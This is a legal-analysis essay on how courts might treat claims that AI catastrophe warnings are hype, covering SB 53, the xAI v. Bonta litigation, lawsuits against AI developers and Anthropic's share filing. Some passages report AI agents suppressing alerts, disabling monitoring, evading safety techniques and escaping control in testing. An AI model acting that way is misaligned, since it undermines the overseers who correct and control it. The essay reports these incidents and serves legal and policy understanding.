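Judges were reluctant to look for bad motives behind a law long before the TikTok case. In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse. He argued that Congress had recently banned the destruction of draft cards to silence opponents of the Vietnam War, and quoted members of Congress as evidence. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), Chief Justice Earl Warren refused to strike down "an otherwise constitutional statute on the basis of an alleged illicit legislative motive". He reasoned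 that only three members had discussed the measure on the floor, and hundreds of others might have voted for it for their own reasons. Congress could also have passed the same law again after a more careful speech.

Under *O'Brien*, evidence that a senator repeated an AI company's talking points would not be enough to invalidate a law. The challenger would have to argue that the law has no legitimate purpose. The constitutional claim closest to Sacks's complaint is that a statute exists only to protect established firms from competition.

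Two appeals courts reached opposite conclusions on that claim in cases about casket sales. Oklahoma allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets, which kept out an online retailer. In *Powers v. Harris* (2004), the Tenth Circuit upheld the law and held that protecting a local industry from competition within the state is a legitimate goal. Judge Deanell Tacha wrote that handing out such favors was the "favored pastime" of state and local governments. Louisiana's funeral board used a similar law against the Benedictine monks of Saint Joseph Abbey, who made plain wooden caskets to support themselves. In *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), the Fifth Circuit struck that law down. Judge Patrick Higginbotham wrote that without some rational public reason, such a law is a "naked transfer of wealth" to funeral homes.

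The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, said in *Merrifield v. Lockyer* (2008) that protectionism for its own sake is not a legitimate purpose. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took the opposite view and sided with the Tenth in *Sensational Smiles v. Mullen* (2015), a case about teeth whitening. A company could therefore at least raise the argument against SB 53, but a federal judge in New York would have to reject it against the RAISE Act.

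Even in California the argument would probably fail. Louisiana lost because the court rejected all of its public reasons. The state claimed to be protecting grieving customers and public health, but it did not require a casket for burial, set standards for caskets, or train funeral directors to choose them. A rule that makes developers report serious AI accidents is obviously connected to safety, whoever asked for it. The monks were also shut out of the market completely, whereas SB 53 puts its main duties on the richest developers.

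Evidence about lobbying also counts against the challenger. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. But a large company that wanted to keep out competitors would need duties heavy enough to hurt them.

### Warnings with hidden sponsors

Suppose a challenger could prove that large companies had secretly paid apparently independent people to frighten legislators, which would be much worse than having an interest. The Supreme Court considered almost exactly this situation in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961).

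After the Second World War, trucks were taking freight from the railroads, so twenty-four eastern railroads hired a public relations firm, Carl Byoir & Associates, to turn the public and lawmakers against trucking. The firm produced material about trucks damaging roads and endangering other drivers, and made it look like the spontaneous opinion of civic groups and independent citizens. The campaign helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. A group of truckers sued under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, and won in the lower courts.

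The justices reversed unanimously. Justice Hugo Black called the deception reprehensible but wrote that it was "of no consequence so far as the Sherman Act is concerned". He reasoned that the act regulates business and that Congress had not meant it to punish people for asking the government for laws. People who want a law often hope it will help them and hurt a competitor, which Black thought "neither unusual nor illegal". If lobbying for gain were unlawful, legislators would lose much of their information, because the people who know most about an industry usually work in it.

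So even a startup that proved Anthropic had promoted fear to win favorable rules could not recover damages under the antitrust laws. Black did not decide whether a law that results from such a campaign is valid. But a judge who accepts his reasoning, that self-interested persuasion is an ordinary part of making laws, is unlikely to strike down a statute because its supporters had something to gain.

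*Noerr*'s protection has limits. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a private association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a model safety code. The Supreme Court refused to protect them, even though many governments adopted the code as law. SB 53 makes large developers explain how their safety plans take account of industry best practices. If a few of them rigged those practices against their competitors, *Noerr* probably would not protect them. It also does not cover companies that agree among themselves to slow down, rather than asking the government to slow everyone down.

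### Justice Thomas on experts

Opponents of AI regulation may also cite Justice Clarence Thomas. In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on puberty blockers and hormones as treatments for minors with gender dysphoria (distress at a mismatch between a person's sex and gender identity). The law's opponents relied on the views of major medical associations, which supported the treatments. Thomas agreed with the majority and wrote a concurrence, which no other justice joined, about how much respect judges owe to experts.

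He argued that experts have no license to overrule a legislature's choices, that doctors disagreed about the treatments, and that some leading advocates had relied on weak evidence and let ideology influence their guidance. He concluded that when a debate is politically contentious and the science uncertain, "courts should not assume that self-described experts are correct".

That sentence fits the hype charge, and a lawyer attacking an AI law would quote it. Much of the evidence about catastrophe comes from a small professional community that critics accuse of being ideological. But Thomas was rejecting an attempt to use experts against a law. If a trade association called professors to testify that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, California could quote him in reply, because the professors would be asking a judge to put their opinion above the legislature's.

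Which side benefits depends on the legal test. Tennessee needed only a reasonable ground for its ban, so uncertainty among experts left the legislature free to choose. Under intermediate or strict scrutiny, the state must justify the law with evidence, and it has more to prove if the judge won't assume that its experts are right. Thomas's record fits this reading. In a 1997 speech case, he voted with O'Connor and the other dissenters, who wanted more skepticism toward the broadcasters.

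### A challenge to SB 53

If a trade association with at least one large frontier developer among its members sued to block SB 53, arguing that the warnings behind it were hype, it would first challenge the duties to publish safety plans and risk assessments and to report incidents, because these require speech. It would have a weaker case against the whistleblower protection and the duty to follow a published plan, because these mainly govern conduct.

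The judge would first choose a legal test. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the three tests that courts use for laws that compel companies to speak. The most lenient is named after *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisement.

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show | What the hype charge can do |
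|---|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review | Facts about a product that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | Help show that the facts are controversial, so that a stricter test applies |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Weaken a record that consists mostly of interested people's predictions |
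| Strict scrutiny | Speech that is not commercial, when the law dictates its content | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Do the most damage, because the state loses if its evidence is ambiguous |

The hype charge could be most useful to the association at this first step. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down required cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. Scientists disagreed about the risks, so judges did not consider the warnings uncontroversial. The association would argue that scientists disagree far more about AI catastrophe. It could cite Yann LeCun, Arvind Narayanan and the spread of answers in Katja Grace's survey, and it would not need to prove that anyone was biased.

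The cancer-warning cases create an uncomfortable incentive. If scientific disagreement is enough to win a stricter test, a company that dislikes a warning has good reason to pay for disagreement, as the cigarette makers did. A judge could ask whether people whom no company pays also disagree. In the AI debate they do, since Narayanan disputes the warnings and has no evident stake in weak regulation.

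California would answer that SB 53 doesn't make anyone say that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. The glyphosate warning told customers something the manufacturer denied. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety plan, which is a factual account of what the company does, and reports its own assessment, so it can say that it tested a model and found no serious danger.

The assessment is more vulnerable than the plan. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to report on risks their products posed to children, because the companies had to "opine on" those risks. A catastrophic risk assessment also requires a company to give an opinion. The judge might therefore apply the lenient test to the plan and a stricter one to the assessment.

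If the judge chooses intermediate scrutiny for both, the dispute would be over whether the legislators had reason to think the danger was real, since nobody would dispute that preventing mass deaths is an important goal. The association would say that the bill's sponsors, several witnesses and the companies that supported it all had something to gain. If the record contained no other evidence, O'Connor's dissent would give the association a promising basis for attacking the law.

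SB 53's findings also cite the work of an expert group that Governor Newsom asked to advise the state after he vetoed SB 1047. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had co-founded an AI company. Her interests and her earlier position both pointed away from heavy regulation. The group reported in June 2025 that the evidence of serious risks had grown, and it recommended more transparency. Her participation strengthens the record just as the cable companies' own expert strengthened the broadcasters' record.

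The association could still reply that the group relied partly on developers' published tests of their own models. That is a fair objection to the evidence on biological weapons, much of which only the developers could collect. California could answer with later evidence, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and METR's investigation of it, because Kennedy considered material that the parties had added after Congress passed the cable law. The association could add new evidence too, and each side could question the other's paid experts about their fees and funders.

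The association would then have to choose between arguing that SB 53 protects the largest developers and arguing that it leaves out dangerous models from small developers, which suggests that the legislature did not take the danger seriously. These arguments undermine each other because the exemption for companies with less revenue is both the state's best answer to the charge of protectionism and the association's best evidence that the law fits its purpose badly. Intermediate scrutiny doesn't require a perfect fit, so California could explain that it started with the companies most likely to build the most capable models.

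The argument that the law's remedy doesn't work looks more dangerous to the state than an attack on the witnesses. Even if the danger is real, the judge has to ask whether publishing a plan helps prevent a catastrophe. A company could publish a vague plan and carry on as before. California would need evidence that disclosure changes what companies do, perhaps because employees, journalists and insurers can compare the plan with the company's conduct. The association can make this argument without accusing anyone of hype, and in response the state would rely mainly on Newsom's group, which recommended transparency.

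If the judge chose strict scrutiny, the state's position would be much worse. When California tried to stop the sale of violent video games to children, it asked for the deference that Congress had received in the cable case. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), Justice Antonin Scalia refused because the law restricted speech based on its content. The state "bears the risk of uncertainty", he wrote, and ambiguous proof would not be enough. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are inherently uncertain, so under that test the association might win even if the judge thought every witness for the law was honest and disinterested.

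### Where the real cases stand

No company appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The case most likely to affect them is *xAI v. Bonta*, which challenges a different California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued in the Central District of California on December 29, 2025. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (quoted in Simpson, 2026).

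On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare products, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient test. He wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

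Part of his ruling bears on attacks against a law's supporters. xAI quoted a legislative analysis to argue that the legislature's real aim was to root out certain kinds of bias in training data. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that Bernal traced the language to the testimony of a supporter of the bill. Because no legislator had said it and nothing in the statute required companies to report on bias, he did not attribute the supporter's aim to the law. By the same reasoning, a judge would not treat the motives of Amodei or the Center for AI Safety as California's motives for passing SB 53.

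xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Bernal has paused his own proceedings, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a victory for xAI would not finally decide whether AB 2013 is constitutional.

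The judges could still say a good deal about which test applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny and California wants the lenient test. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could threaten SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act, and that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis to sue. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for a group that supports California, expects the state to win, but he worries that repeated requests for injunctions could make AI laws go in and out of effect unpredictably. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that SB 53, unlike AB 2013, lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, which should help it.

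Published accounts of the filings don't show anyone in the case arguing that the warnings are hype, and neither side has much reason to argue it. California defends AB 2013 as a way to inform the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Rashkovich's group and 28 other scholars and organizations filed a brief that gives further reasons for the law, including privacy, public health and the presence of child sexual abuse images in training data. The summary of that brief in S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) does not list catastrophe among the reasons. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a separate brief that also relies on what users need to know.

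xAI's suits against other states are further still from the question. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over a law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined on its side. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes an assistant attorney general who accused the state of spreading a "woke DEI ideology" through AI products. That is an attack on the law's purpose, but it concerns ideology, not exaggerated danger. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until a judge rules on the company's request for an injunction, which xAI was to file once the state had finished writing its regulations, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

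In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on tools that make realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. A federal judge refused an injunction on September 4, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

The Justice Department has a task force for challenging state AI laws. If the department sued over SB 53, it would probably argue that the law conflicts with federal policy or burdens interstate commerce, rather than that the warnings are hype, even though President Trump has called the danger a hoax. It could win on the conflict argument without discussing whether AI is dangerous.

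Judges may have to consider the charge sooner in lawsuits against AI companies than in challenges to safety laws. In November 2026, advocacy groups sued several AI companies and asked for a freeze on their models, according to Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026). A state defending a safety law can ask a judge to respect its legislature's forecast, but private groups have to prove the danger with their own witnesses. The companies' lawyers would therefore have good reason to ask who funds those witnesses and how they arrived at their predictions.

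## When a developer's own warnings are quoted against it

The groups that sued in November can avoid some questions about their own interests by quoting the companies. A defense lawyer gains little by asking who funds Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, if the warning shown in court came from Dario Amodei. Anthropic then has to explain its chief executive's words. If he meant the warnings, they help show that Anthropic could foresee the harm, but if they were hype, the company may have misled its customers or investors.

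A plaintiff can make both accusations in the same suit. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 over harm to minors and a mass shooting. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the ten claims include negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. The state accused the defendants of trying to win the AI race "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT".

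A developer whose warnings are quoted against it can answer that it believed them and took sensible precautions. Foreseeing a danger does not by itself make a company careless. Carmakers know that some people will die in their cars, and courts ask whether, for example, the brakes were reasonably safe. The dispute would then be about the developer's precautions, and test logs are much better evidence of those than a chief executive's essays.

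### The rules on quoting and boasting

Courts usually exclude hearsay, but Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts an opposing party's own statements, and California has a similar rule. One reason is that a party can't reasonably complain that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. The statement need not have hurt the speaker when it was made, so Anthropic couldn't keep its own warning out of evidence by arguing that the warning was good for business. A warning is more believable if the speaker stood to lose by making it, but that affects only the warning's weight as evidence.

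The speaker also doesn't need to have used an expert's method. In *Musk v. Altman*, the judge barred Stuart Russell from repeating other people's estimates of the probability of extinction. If a plaintiff offered Amodei's own estimate against Anthropic, the hearsay rule would not exclude it, though a judge could still find it unfairly prejudicial.

The exemption has limits that matter for several famous quotations:

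- A statement counts only against the party that made it. Amodei's estimate is not evidence against Google.
- In federal court, an employee's statement about his work counts against his employer if he made it while he worked there. Evan Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan yet could qualify, but anything Jacob Coxon wrote after leaving could not. California is stricter and generally requires that the speaker had authority to speak for the company.
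- Altman's February 2015 warning about superhuman AI came months before OpenAI existed, so he could hardly have been speaking for it. In the Florida case he is a defendant himself, so his own words count against him whatever their date.

A lawyer can avoid some of these limits by offering a statement to show what a company knew, rather than that the statement was true. Hearsay rules don't apply to that use.

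Puffery is sales talk too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on, such as "the best coffee in town". Courts usually dismiss legal claims based on it, but a seller who falsely promises "no caffeine" can lose in court. Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview exploited Firefox flaws 181 times is specific enough to be proved false. Amodei's remark that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" is closer to puffery. The same distinction applies to reassurances, since "our test computers have no internet connection" can be checked but "we take safety seriously" promises almost nothing.

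A customer would have a weak lawsuit over exaggerated danger, because a buyer whose software turns out to be safer than advertised has usually lost nothing. A security firm that paid extra for hacking skills the model lacked would have a better case. Deception claims about safeguards are stronger than those about exaggerated danger.

### The nonprofits' suit

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to use California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, to freeze development of the most advanced models.

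Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) devotes much of its opening to the defendants' own warnings. It quotes Altman saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", Elon Musk comparing AI development to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The nonprofits then write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

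The nonprofits therefore use the warnings to prove both that the companies knew of the danger and that the danger is real. The quotations are better evidence of the companies' knowledge than of the danger itself. Altman went on to say that there would be "great companies" in the meantime, so OpenAI could call his remark a joke, but it would then have to concede that its chief executive jokes about the end of the world. Amodei's estimate of about 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Mark Zuckerberg said only that superhuman AI raised concerns about misuse and human control, so Meta has less to explain than its rivals.

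The complaint also lists incidents that don't depend on anyone's forecast, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. These incidents support the claim that developers can't fully control their models, but they are far less serious than the deaths of everyone on the planet, which the complaint also mentions.

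According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include building AI that improves itself and developing artificial general intelligence. The Unfair Competition Law mostly prohibits conduct that other laws already forbid. The nonprofits must show that this work breaks one of those laws or is unfair in itself, and an executive's warning cannot settle either question.

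Private plaintiffs under this law must also have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice, which may help the nonprofits. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports skepticism among lawyers about suing over an existential threat before a disaster happens. On November 13, Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

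### California's suit against OpenAI

Four days after the nonprofits sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

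Bonta relies on OpenAI's records of its own models more than on predictions about extinction. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two of them. In early October the company reported that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later its researchers reported that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A judge can test such statements against logs and experiments, so they are much stronger evidence than a remark Altman made in 2015. But OpenAI published both after the July attack, so Bonta must show that the company knew of the problems earlier.

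He also alleges deception. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he claims in the complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The dates will matter, because an escape in May, unlike one in August, would have put the company on notice before the attack. The figure of 27 is misleading only if OpenAI gave people reason to think it was complete.

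OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom Bonta chose to sue, but it is a poor answer on foreseeability, since OpenAI could have planned for a problem that every lab had identified. Pusateri also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published since July, which are the sort of documents Bonta quotes.

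The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on how the judge counts violations. If each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents were one violation, the two OpenAI entities would owe about $265,000 together. If each misled user were one, each entity would owe $2.5 billion for a million users. The case is at its earliest stage, and no judge appears to have ruled on any part of it.

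The suit could make developers less candid. Evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies aren't discouraged from making them. The rules give much less protection to published accounts of what went wrong. A company that expects plaintiffs to quote its reports may publish fewer of them, unless a law such as SB 53 requires them.

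### The antitrust suit

In the oldest of the three suits, filed September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They argue that Amodei's September 12 essay calling for a slowdown, and the approving replies from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis that day, amounted to an agreement among rivals, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less.

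Antitrust law lets competitors make the same decision separately but not agree to restrain competition. An essay followed by public approval is weak evidence of an agreement, especially if nobody settled how much to slow down or for how long. Altman's reply helps the subscribers more than the essay does, because he wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new law before beginning the work. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver, which suggests that he saw the legal problem but also that he thought the companies had not yet made a deal.

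Sincere belief in the danger would not be much of a defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI companies could still defend joint safety standards that leave them free to compete, but the claim that racing would kill people sounds much like the engineers' argument.

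Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among powerful companies control its safety, so he is not calling the danger hype. His clients don't object to the companies asking the government for rules, and *Noerr* would protect such requests anyway. Their position is close to Dave Karpf's view that someone other than the companies should set the pace.

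Both sides could quote Anthropic's later share-offering document. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as saying that the company will not pace development alone and that the whole industry must take part. The subscribers could argue that each company's slowdown therefore depended on the others, and Anthropic could answer that no joint slowdown had started. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November also makes it harder to show that customers lost anything. The court does not appear to have ruled since.

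In the published accounts, none of the three sets of plaintiffs accuses a developer of inventing the danger. They have little reason to, because the nonprofits' and California's cases depend on the danger being real, and the subscribers could win even if it is.

### The share offering

Investors are the most likely to sue over an exaggeration. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares, contained an important false statement or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove the company intended to deceive them. The directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable unless they show they investigated carefully.

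The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it proves wrong, but it can create liability if the speaker didn't hold it or left out facts needed to keep it from being misleading. If Anthropic told a court that it had exaggerated the danger, it would be saying that its officers had signed a document they didn't believe.

Before the filing, The State of AI, a news site, argued that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk for five years with little consequence, and that a document carrying legal liability would be different. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26, carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged its accuracy, so any reason to trust it more than the company's earlier statements must come from the threat of lawsuits. The table compares passages from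 the filing, quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) and Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), with earlier public statements by Amodei and Hubinger.

| Subject | Public warning | Securities filing |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction of humanity | Amodei has put the chance at 10% to 25% | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or give it great autonomy |
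| Agents acting alone | Amodei feared that a swarm could seize the internet within 6 to 12 months | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
| Control of the models | Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Models have become better at evading some safety techniques, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are |
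| Cost of a disaster | Amodei spoke of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars | The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it |

The public warnings give dates and probabilities, while the quoted passages of the filing mostly use "could" and "may". Mowshowitz, who fears AI far more than most investors do, thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" and treated misaligned models as an ordinary business problem. If fear helped sell shares, the filing would probably sound at least as alarming as the public warnings, because it was written to sell them. A critic could reply that Amodei had already frightened people, so the filing didn't need to, and Ortutay does describe the combination of enormous risk and potential as Anthropic's main selling point.

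The sale doesn't settle whether the warnings are hype. Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Buyers may have ignored the warnings or taken them as proof that the technology is powerful. They may also have reasoned that extinction is not worth pricing in, because selling their shares wouldn't protect them from it.

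Critics can also object that companies list every conceivable risk in these documents to protect themselves. Shareholders sue over too little warning and almost never over too much, so lawyers add warnings freely. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section ran to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, but that the filing by Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, had 50,400. Anthropic also had to cover its unusual ownership structure and its dispute with the Pentagon, so the section's length is weak evidence about extinction risk.

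The objection is strong against the sentence on existential risk, which Anthropic's lawyers might have included whatever its leaders believed, but weaker against statements about what has already happened. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit revived a lawsuit accusing Google's parent company of warning that security problems might occur when it already knew of one. Anthropic says in the filing that its models write a growing share of its code and have become better at evading safety techniques. A shareholder could disprove those claims with internal records, and they make the company look worse, so they deserve more trust there than in an essay. Appearing in the filing adds much less credibility to a forecast that AI may threaten humanity.

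Warning too much can also hurt a developer. Anthropic amended the filing on November 10, and two days later the nonprofits quoted its passage on insurance in their complaint. If a Claude model ever caused a disaster, Anthropic could cite that passage as proof that it had warned shareholders, but the victims' lawyers could also use it in court to show that Anthropic knew of the risk.
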